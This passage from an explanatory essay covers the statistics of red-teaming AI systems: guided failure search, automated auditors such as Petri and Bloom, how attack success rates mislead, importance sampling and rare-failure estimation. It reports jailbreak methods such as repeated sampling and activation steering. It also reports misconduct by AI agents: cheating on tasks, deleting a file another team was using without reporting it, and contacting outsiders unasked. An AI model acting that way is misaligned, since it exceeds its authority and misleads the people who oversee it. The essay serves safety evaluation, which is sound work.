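| Expected episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Expected episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |

The savings in time were smaller because the predictor took time to train. For the humanoid, random testing took about 77 hours to find a failure, while the search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, making it 61 times as fast. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent had needed to learn to stand.

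Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 had never fallen, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as a random choice among them. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the latest version was not necessarily the best.

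### What the search has to follow

These gains depend on the weak and strong agents failing in related ways. Suppose an early version of the humanoid falls from 40% of badly balanced poses and 0.4% of the others, while the finished version falls from 0.04% and 0.0004%. A predictor trained only on the early version would overestimate the finished version's failure rate a thousandfold, but it would still rank the poses correctly, and the search uses only the ranking. If the finished version fell only from a pose that the early version handled well, the predictor would steer the search away from that pose.

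More generally, suppose a search tests only the share s of cases that look most dangerous, and that these cases account for a share c of all failures. If the failure rate over all cases is p, the rate among the tested cases is

p × c/s

If the most suspicious 1% of cases contain half of the failures, a test drawn from them is 50 times as likely to find a failure as a random test. If they contain 1% of the failures, it is no more likely to find one, and if they contain 0.1%, it is only a tenth as likely. Uneven sampling also did worse than random testing in the film-review experiments, though by a smaller factor.

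A search can beat random testing only if failures share features it can detect, such as a similar pose or topic, or if some score rises as inputs get closer to one that fails. If exactly one of N inputs fails and the others give no clue to which one it is, every order of testing takes (N + 1)/2 attempts on average. Some triggers in language models may be isolated in this way.

Past failures can guide the search, but they can also mislead. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the agent from every starting condition that had made it fail during training. This found failures in the typical humanoid agent after about 10,000 episodes, 11 times as fast as random testing but far slower than the predictor. In one humanoid agent it found none, although that agent still fell in random testing. The agent had learned to handle those particular poses but still had the general weakness.

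### Automated auditors

Current tools apply the same ideas to whole conversations. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, in which one language model, the auditor, tries to draw bad behaviour out of another, the target. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. The auditor plans an approach, plays the user, and invents the results of any tools the target tries to use. If an approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A third model scores the transcripts so that people can read the worst ones first.

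Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Some models working as agents inside fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that this behaviour depended heavily on how much independence the instructions gave the model and on whether the company's leaders were involved. Models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless things, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. A test set built from a list of harms would probably not include such a case, and a single transcript is enough to show that the behaviour exists.

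The scores are less informative than the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which uses 181 scenarios, warns that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". It recommends using the scores mainly to compare models, and suggests testing drafts of new scenarios on older models, which misbehave more readily. Uesato and colleagues relied on weaker agents for the same reason. Their approach shares a limit with this advice, because a scenario that draws no misbehaviour from an older model may still expose a fault that only newer models have.

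*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for use once a researcher knows which behaviour to look for. One model uses a description of the behaviour to generate scenarios likely to produce it, and others play these out with the target model and score the results. The tool reports the share of conversations in which the behaviour was clearly present. Because the scenarios are designed to produce the behaviour, this share does not measure how often it occurs in real use.

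To check that the tool could detect a behaviour, the researchers gave ten models secret instructions to behave oddly and compared each with an unaltered copy. Nine of the ten scored clearly higher than their copies. The tenth had instructions to promote itself, but its unaltered copy did so just as much. Results also depended on which model conducted the conversations. When GPT-5 tested a model with instructions to become increasingly peppy, the altered and unaltered versions scored only about one point apart on a ten-point scale, compared with about six points when other models conducted the test.

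These tools are now part of routine testing. Anthropic says it has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic added Bloom to Petri and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders would see the results as neutral.

### Judging a search by the repaired system

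Finding many faults does not necessarily make a system safer. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) proposed judging a testing method by how often the software fails in use after developers have repaired everything the tests revealed. The paper compared random draws from expected use with "debug testing", which looks for failures.

They divided a program's failures into regions, each a set of inputs that a single repair would fix. Let qᵢ be the chance that a request in ordinary use falls in region i, and dᵢ the chance that one test in the search does. A region remains after T tests only if every test missed it, so the expected failure rate after repair is

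after a search: Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T

after random draws: Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T

Suppose an assistant has eleven faults. One makes it invent a phone number in 1 request in 200. The other ten make it explain how to produce a poison, each in response to a different strange role-play set-up. Each set-up occurs in one ordinary request in a million. A red team looking for dangerous instructions has a 1% chance per test of finding each of these ten faults, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of noticing the invented phone numbers. The developer can run 1,000 tests and repairs every fault found.

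| | Average number of faults found | Expected failures per million ordinary requests after repair |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | 0 | 5,010 |
| Search | 10 | about 4,950 |
| Random draws | 1 | about 43 |

The red team reports ten successes but has prevented only about 1% of the failures that users would encounter. Random testing usually finds only the phone-number fault, but fixing it removes nearly all of the failures. Frankl and colleagues call the red team's situation the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing faults with no real benefit to users.

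Even very good intuition about where faults lie may not help enough. In one of their examples, a program has one large fault that affects 1 use in 100 and five small ones that each affect 1 use in 1,000. The developer wants to bring the total failure rate down to at most 1 in 100 by fixing the faults that six tests find. Random tests achieve this about 6% of the time, almost always by finding the large fault. A search with a 50% chance of finding each small fault and a 1% chance of finding the large one finds at least one fault 97% of the time. It meets the target only 4% of the time, because that requires finding either the large fault or all five small ones.

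For systems that must be extremely reliable, Frankl and colleagues consider searching for failures the only option with some hope of further improvement, though it cannot show that the system has reached the required reliability. In the example, once the assistant's phone numbers are fixed, another 1,000 random draws have only a 1% chance of finding any of the ten remaining faults, while the red team would almost certainly find all ten. A developer with 2,000 tests should use some for each method.

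Their calculation assumes that a repair removes the whole region, but repairing a single jailbreak may not do that. Tests of a repair should therefore include cases that were not used to design it. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, then tested the best methods on benchmarks Claude had not seen and on Petri. The improvements carried over, which is good evidence that the repairs were not limited to the original test cases. The failure rate in real use could still have changed by more or less than the benchmark scores.

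### When an attacker chooses the input

Frankl and colleagues measure a fault only by how often it causes failures, not by how serious those failures are, though they say in a footnote that seriousness varies greatly in practice. In the example, an invented phone number is a nuisance, while instructions for a poison could kill someone. If giving those instructions is more than about 490 times as bad as inventing a phone number, the red team's ten repairs prevent more harm than the single repair from random testing.

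The comparison changes much more if some users are attackers, because qᵢ then no longer describes how often people will trigger a fault. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from somebody who wants to make a poison and has read about one of the ten role-play set-ups online. If a share a of requests comes from attackers who use the input x*, the failure rate is

(1 − a) Σ P(x) f(x) + a f(x*)

where P(x) describes the ordinary users. If the developer relied on random testing and left the ten rare faults in place, the assistant will now explain how to produce a poison about 1,010 times in a million requests, instead of 10. The red team's repairs would prevent all of these. They are now the better choice as long as a poison answer is more than about five times as bad as a wrong phone number.

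If attackers search much as a red team does, they are likely to find the faults that the red team finds easily. The detection rate dᵢ may then be a better guide to how often a fault will cause harm than its frequency in ordinary use. The red team in the example concentrated on faults that ordinary users almost never encounter but that an attacker would look for.

Fixing only some of a model's failures protects less against attackers than against accidents. If the red team finds and fixes nine of the ten role-play set-ups, ordinary users will trigger 90% fewer poison answers, but an attacker who knows the tenth will succeed as often as before. The fixes still help if the remaining set-up is harder to discover, so their value depends on how thoroughly the red team searched compared with later attackers.

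## Can deliberately chosen cases yield a failure rate?

A red team that tries 1,000 prompts and gets 50 harmful replies can report a failure rate of 5% on those prompts. To convert this into a failure rate for deployment, an evaluator has to know how much more often the team tried dangerous inputs than ordinary users do. Most red teams don't keep the records needed to work this out.

The earlier formula for a search shows what is missing. If the tests come from a share s of real requests that contains a share c of all failures, the measured rate is p × c/s, where p is the failure rate in deployment. Therefore

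p = measured rate × s/c

Suppose the team's prompts are typical of the riskiest 1% of requests, and half of all failures occur there. A measured rate of 5% then implies a failure rate of 0.1% in deployment. If the prompts are instead typical of one request in a million, and 1% of failures occur there, the same 5% implies a rate of 0.0005%, 200 times lower. The 50 harmful replies would look the same in both cases. Another 10,000 prompts from the same team would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not reveal s or c.

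### What an attack success rate measures

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counted as successful. Comparing two models or two attack methods is a more modest use of these rates, but Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft found that even these comparisons often fail.

The argument starts with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Those numbers describe the patients in the trial. To conclude that the new treatment is better, one must also make an inference about other patients and assume that three-year survival is the right measure of "better". Doctors would reject a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, but jailbreak studies often make a similar mistake.

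Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to write down a threat model with three parts: exact criteria for a successful attack, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The threat model and the rule for combining repeated attempts define the estimand, which is the quantity an attack success rate is meant to measure. Two attack success rates can be compared if their estimands are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each reported rate measures its estimand accurately (measurement validity).

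One of their examples of incoherence involves Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings that control a model's choice of words. Huang and colleagues reported that it succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for a method that adds a string of odd characters to the request. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the other method sampled only one. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%.

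The number of attempts changes the estimand. In the notation used earlier, f(x) is the chance that one response to input x is a failure. With one response per request, the attack success rate estimates the average of f(x). With K responses per request, of which one success is enough, it estimates the average of

1 − (1 − f(x))^K

Suppose one model always complies with 20 out of 100 harmful requests and never with the rest, while another complies with each of the 100 requests a fifth of the time. With one attempt per request, both have a success rate of 20%. With 49 attempts per request, the first model's rate is still 20%, but the second's is almost exactly 100%.

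Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of a harmful reply to a small chance. The settings therefore mattered mostly when each request was tried many times.

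Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the plain request. An earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts at each request but had sent the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of the plain requests succeeded, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is uncertain, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage probably came from the extra attempts.

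Measurement can also fail even when two failure rates estimate the same quantity. Suppose attacks on two models truly succeed half of the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, it catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the expected reported rate is 60%. For the second, the figures are 76% and 16%, so the expected rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Similarly, two kinds of judge often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

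The test prompts can be invalid too. Chu and colleagues reported attack success rates of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities that OpenAI prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category and found only one where a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

None of this counts against using red teaming to find examples of failures, which the paper explicitly exempts. An attack success rate that meets both conditions describes what happens when somebody pursues a harmful goal under the stated circumstances. To estimate a deployment rate, the evaluator also needs to know how often people pursue such a goal under those circumstances.

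### Benchmarks built from a model's mistakes

Language model researchers had a related dispute in 2021. Models were getting nearly perfect scores on many benchmarks, so some researchers built harder ones from questions that an existing model, called the adversary, got wrong. They either filtered the easy questions out of a large set or asked people to write new ones that fooled the adversary. Kiela and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a platform where people could write such questions, arguing that models with high benchmark scores still failed on simple challenge cases.

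Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that these methods make current models score badly without making the test a better measure of ability. If the adversary handles some necessary skill well, the filter removes the questions that test it. A later model could then lose that skill without scoring any lower.

The method is also biased against the adversary. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 40 of those questions are the same. If a researcher keeps only the questions that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. If the researcher keeps only the questions that B gets wrong, the scores are reversed, although the models are equally accurate on the full set.

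In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang and colleagues (2021) filtered evaluation data with 18 adversary models. Stronger adversaries produced harder tests, but the ranking of the evaluated models often depended heavily on the choice of adversary. The filter also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons came to depend on the questions with the least certain answers.

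Safety evaluators face the same problem when they reuse prompts that made an earlier model misbehave. In OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, such prompts predicted the direction of large changes between releases barely better than guessing. They can show whether a developer has fixed known faults, but the score is weak evidence of how common the remaining faults are.

### A cheating rate over 25 scenarios

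A current example is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst score, 62.8%.

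Every model faces the same scenarios, so a gap as large as 0.8% versus 62.8% is strong evidence that the models behave differently on tasks like these. Smaller gaps are less certain. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%.

The score does not estimate how often an agent cheats at work. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, and the average weights them equally, regardless of how often real users set such tasks. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as an agent that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. If the scenario in which the first agent cheats corresponds to one real task in 10,000, that agent will cheat far less often than the second, but at a company where it corresponds to a third of the tasks, the agent will cheat on a third of them. The confidence interval cannot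 account for this because it contains no information about real tasks. A company choosing an agent would learn more from the results for the scenarios closest to its own work.

Undetected cheating is another source of error. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations and advises readers to treat the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST similarly says that its cheating figures are what its current tool detected, not absolute claims about any model.

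The success rate in Gray Swan's public red-teaming contests depends heavily on whether one counts attempts or participants. The company counted 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. The first rate estimates the chance that one message from a motivated attacker works, and the second estimates the chance that such an attacker eventually succeeds. Neither rate measures how often an ordinary user would get a harmful reply.

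### Correcting for the choice of cases

If the evaluator knows the selection probabilities, simple arithmetic can remove the bias. The failure rate in deployment is Σ P(x) f(x), where P(x) is the probability of input x in real use. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x), its probability in the test, gives

Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution. The evaluator can therefore draw n cases from Q, record yᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and multiply each result by its importance weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x):

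estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ

Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate is right on average as long as Q(x) is above zero for every input that could cause a failure in deployment. A case counts for less if the evaluator was likely to pick it, as in the Horvitz-Thompson formula from the elephant story.

The choice of Q still affects the precision of the estimate, whose variance is

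(1/n) × [Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x) − p²]

where p is the true failure rate. The variance is lowest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x), so the evaluator should favour inputs that are common and inputs that are likely to fail. It becomes very large if the evaluator rarely tests an input that often causes failures in real use.

Suppose now that the company with a budget of 1,000 tests has an assistant that fails on 10% of risky requests and on 1 in 100,000 other requests. The company runs 500 tests on each group, choosing requests at random within the group.

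| | Risky requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 1% | 99% |
| True failure rate | 10% | 0.001% |
| Tests | 500 | 500 |
| Importance weight | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Expected failures in the tests | 50 | 0.005 |

The unweighted failure rate is about 5%, which is 50 times too high. The weighted rate is (50 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 1.98)/1,000, or about 0.1%, which is correct. If Wⱼ is a group's share of real use, pⱼ its failure rate and nⱼ its number of tests, the standard error is

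√(Σ Wⱼ² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nⱼ)

This comes to 0.019 percentage points. The standard error for 1,000 random draws from all requests would be 0.10 points, about five times as large. The company would need roughly 27,000 random draws to match the precision of its 1,000 chosen tests.

The equal split is close to ideal. Neyman showed in 1934 that the best number of tests for each group is proportional to Wⱼ√(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)), which here gives 489 risky requests and 511 others. A more lopsided split can eliminate the whole advantage. With 990 tests on risky requests and 10 on the others, the standard error is again 0.10 points. In the rare run where one of those ten ordinary requests fails, that failure adds 9.9 percentage points to the estimate.

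The standard error is small only if ordinary requests almost never cause failures, and the company does not know that. Its 500 tests on ordinary requests found no failures, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on their failure rate. Those requests could therefore add up to 0.59 points to the overall rate, six times the estimate. If they actually failed 0.1% of the time, the 500 tests would still find no failures in three runs out of five, and the company would report about 0.1% when the truth was 0.2%. Plain random sampling may be better for setting an upper limit, since a single failure in 1,000 random draws gives an upper bound of 0.47%.

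The correction also needs an accurate P(x). If risky requests make up 2% of real use rather than 1%, the true failure rate is about twice the company's estimate. The 500 risky requests must also be drawn at random from those that users send. If a red team writes them, the company knows the weight of the group but not the weight of each case within it.

A developer can still use a red team's discoveries to estimate part of the failure rate. Suppose the team finds that the assistant often fails when a harmful request is written as a story. The developer searches its logs and finds that 2 in 10,000 requests have this form. It replays a random sample of 200 such requests, and the assistant fails on 30. This failure mode therefore contributes about 0.0002 × 15%, or 0.003%, to the overall failure rate. The developer uses the red team's prompts only to decide which requests to look for, not to calculate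 the rate. The overall rate is at least roughly 0.003%, because other failure modes can only add to it.

### Active testing

The company's two groups are a crude guide to where failures occur. *Active Testing* (Kossen et al., 2021) instead uses a statistical model to choose each case. The method is for evaluators who have a large pool of inputs but can check the correct answers for only a few.

1. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how badly the tested model will do on each case in the pool.
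2. The evaluator draws the next case at random, giving a higher probability to cases where the surrogate predicts a large error.
3. A person or other trusted source scores the response.
4. The evaluator updates the surrogate with the new result and repeats the process.

Each draw changes the probabilities for the next one, and no case comes up twice, so the simple weight P(x)/Q(x) no longer applies. If the pool has N cases and the evaluator tests M of them, the correct weight for the m-th result is

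v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

where q is the probability with which the evaluator drew that case from those remaining. If all remaining cases had the same chance, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. A case with twice that chance gets a weight of about one half when the pool is much larger than the sample. As M approaches N, all the weights approach 1, because an evaluator who has tested the whole pool has nothing left to correct.

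The random draw in step 2 is essential because an evaluator who always took the case with the largest predicted error would give every other case zero chance of selection, and no weights could correct the estimate. A bad surrogate makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it if every remaining case has some chance of selection.

The original method takes a lot of computation for large language models, since it requires retraining the surrogate and running large models over the whole pool. Berrada and colleagues (2025) reduced this computation in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. Their surrogate learns from a few examples in its prompt, stays fixed throughout the test, and can be smaller than the model under test. They could also choose good cases without first running the tested model on the pool. Their estimates were much more accurate than those from the same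 number of random cases.

These gains may not carry over to rare safety failures, because the surrogate has to predict roughly where failures occur. Active testing also estimates the failure rate for the pool of test cases. That rate is close to the deployment rate if the pool is a random sample of real requests, but if the pool is a collection of red-team prompts, weighting the results only recovers the average over those prompts.

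### Rare replies to a fixed request

Importance sampling can also help estimate f(x) for a single input when a harmful reply is possible but very rare. Angell and colleagues first measured how common such inputs are. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. They took one reply to each request with the model always choosing its most probable next word, then sampled 10,000 replies per request with ordinary randomness.

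| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one reply judged harmful rises from 1.6% to 74%. The share of replies that are harmful could be far lower, because a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 samples. With so many samples, even a very accurate judge could also produce false alarms on many requests. False alarms probably do not explain most of the increase, though, because the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B.

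Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes too much computation for routine use. Angell and colleagues instead made a less safe version of each model and sampled from it. They compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, took the average difference, and added it to the model's activity as it generated replies. This technique, called activation steering, makes harmful replies more likely without retraining. To keep the replies close to the original model's, they could blend the two versions' word probabilities, or have the unsafe version generate only the opening words and the original finish the reply.

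Each harmful reply is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe model. The evaluator can calculate both from the models' word probabilities, and so knows the selection probabilities exactly, which is almost never true of human red teaming.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000, and the unsafe version does so half the time. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. If each of these is 5,000 times less probable under the original model, each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Together they count as 0.05 failures, and dividing by 500 replies gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's true rate. An evaluator who sampled 500 replies from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any harmful reply.

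In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to produce matching estimates. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless questions, and the reduction in samples was greatest where the bad behaviour was rarest.

An accurate estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar requests. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, the chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For example, when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer. For one rewording with the same meaning, the chance was 19%.

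They then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. Their method was similar to the tail extrapolation that Jones and colleagues used, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the requests at random, so nearly every request in the second group was closely related to some in the first. Predicting the worst case among requests on new topics would be harder.

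The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. The researchers tested it on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. The method can also underestimate the failure rate if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful reply, each 1 time in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives the first kind half the time but the second only 1 time in a million. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version would almost certainly include the first kind but not the second, so the estimate would be about half the true rate.

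### Rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the opposite problem, in which the model is deterministic and only a tiny share of inputs makes it fail. They point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the evaluator can compute how much more often the method picks each input than random sampling from the original distribution would.

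They studied artificial failures so that they could check their estimates. They generated random strings from eight simple distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, and asked how often very small language models would choose a particular next word or word fragment. They ran each model on 4.3 billion strings to get reference values. They then tested each estimation method on outcomes with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, allowing only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, random sampling would nearly always miss the outcome.

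Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the chosen output and then apply importance weights. A third works without such a search. It records the model's internal activity on n random strings, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different strings. This gives n² artificial records, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 strings, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the chosen output. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

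The two search methods were the most accurate, but they often returned an estimate of exactly zero because they had found no input that worked. Wu and Hilton's accuracy formula gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities. An evaluator in practice could not make this adjustment, because the true probability is what the evaluator is trying to estimate.

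Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same test problems with a scoring formula that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Without the adjustment, the search methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outcomes. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high, especially for those outcomes.

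They also adapted a technique called multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones.

1. Draw a large number of cases and score how close each is to a failure.
2. Set a threshold that only some of the cases reach, record their share, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the surviving cases and change the copies slightly at random, rejecting any change that falls below the threshold.
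4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the cases are failures, then multiply the recorded shares.

If half of the cases survive each round, 30 rounds reach an event with a probability of 1/2³⁰, about one in a billion. With 1,000 cases per round, the evaluator can estimate that probability from tens of thousands of cases instead of billions, though changing the copies takes additional work.

Small random changes to text tend to produce nonsense, so Parulekar and Liu changed the model's internal activity instead. Their score was the margin by which the chosen output led or trailed its strongest competitor. This method avoids many of the zeros, but it relies on a fitted statistical model of which internal states are normal. Some of the extreme states it reaches may not correspond to any text a user could type.

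Which method did better depended on how heavily different errors were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates by the same factor were penalized about equally, multilevel splitting did best on two of the three models and roughly tied with recombination on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate. Under Wu and Hilton's formula, for example, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4. A regulator worried about a catastrophe might well prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

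These results all come from models with one to four layers that were given random strings and produced a single word or word fragment. The reference values for the rarest outcomes are uncertain because a one-in-a-billion outcome occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion strings. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic tool, not a way to certify that a model is safe.

### Inputs that the search never reaches

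Reweighting corrects for cases that the evaluator tested too often or too seldom, but it cannot correct for cases with no chance of selection. Let U be the set of inputs that the search can never produce. On average, the weighted estimate equals

true failure rate − Σ P(x) f(x), summed over U

The missing sum can be anything from zero to the share of real use that falls in U. Suppose a search produces only single messages, but 30% of real use is longer conversations. Even with no sampling error, a weighted estimate of 0.1% is then compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.1% to 30.1%. If the evaluator also tests 300 randomly drawn longer conversations and sees no failures, the upper end falls to about 0.4%.

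An input can also be out of reach in practice even when its selection probability is above zero. Suppose one real request in a million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, and each test in a search has a one in a billion chance of using it. A search of 10,000 tests has a 99.999% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the estimate leaves out the failures it causes. About one search in 100,000 finds the phrase, and that failure then gets a weight of 1,000 and adds ten percentage points to the estimate. The average estimate over all possible searches is still exactly right.

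Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. A hash is a scrambled code designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. Any search for such an input would fail, so importance sampling would estimate the output's probability as zero. Yet that probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Although the search methods did better in their experiments, Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that analyse a model's internal activity, because these could offer new ways to make rare failures less likely. Using importance sampling for that purpose amounts to the existing approach of finding failures and training the model on them.

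Evaluators who cannot look inside the model can reserve part of the budget for random draws from expected use. If a fifth of the tests are such draws and the rest come from the search, no input has a test probability below a fifth of its deployment probability, so no importance weight can exceed 5. The evaluator would probably still miss the one-in-a-million phrase, but could bound the rate of failures that the search had missed. If 2,000 of 10,000 tests were random draws and none revealed a failure of a kind that the search had missed, the 95% upper bound on the combined rate of such failures would be about 0.15%.

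## What does a search that finds nothing show?

A red team can use up its budget without finding a failure. Importance weights don't help in that case, because the estimate is zero whatever the weights are. But the evaluator can still calculate the likelihood ratio of finding no failures.

### A clean result on a fixed set of prompts

Suppose an unsafe model fails each prompt with probability p₁, a safe model fails each with a lower probability p₀, and the results are independent. A model with failure probability p passes all n prompts with probability (1 − p)^n, so a clean result has the likelihood ratio

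[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n

Kaur, a researcher at the security company APIsec, works this out for 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench. If unsafe models fail 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who started with a 50% probability that the model is unsafe would lower it only to 44%. The change is small partly because the two failure rates are close. If "safe" meant that the model never failed, the ratio would be 0.59 and the probability would fall to 37%.

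For small failure rates, the logarithm of the ratio is about −n(p₁ − p₀). To reach a ratio of τ, the evaluator therefore needs about

n = −ln τ/(p₁ − p₀)

clean prompts. If safe models fail half as often as unsafe ones, a ratio of 1/10 takes 458 prompts when unsafe models fail 1% of the time, 4,602 when they fail 0.1% of the time and 46,049 when they fail 0.01% of the time. The eight public test sets that Kaur examined contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of a clean result on 520 prompts and a 12% chance on 2,100.

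A clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds that a model is unsafe if unsafe models fail less than about once in 72,000 prompts. Kaur concludes that evaluators of such rare harms should stop asking for larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence. This conclusion assumes that the prompts trigger failures at a low, fixed rate. If a search makes unsafe models fail more often, a clean result can lower the odds further.

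### When a clean result is stronger evidence than a failure

If exactly one of the 520 prompts produces a failure, the likelihood ratio is

(p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(n − 1)

For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the failure alone would double the odds that the model is unsafe, but the 519 passes reduce that factor to 1.54.

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence in opposite directions when their likelihood ratios multiply to 1. If safe models fail half as often as unsafe ones, this happens when the unsafe models' failure rate per prompt, p₁, is about (ln 2)/n, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts.

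| Failure rates, unsafe against safe | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Likelihood ratio of one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% against 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

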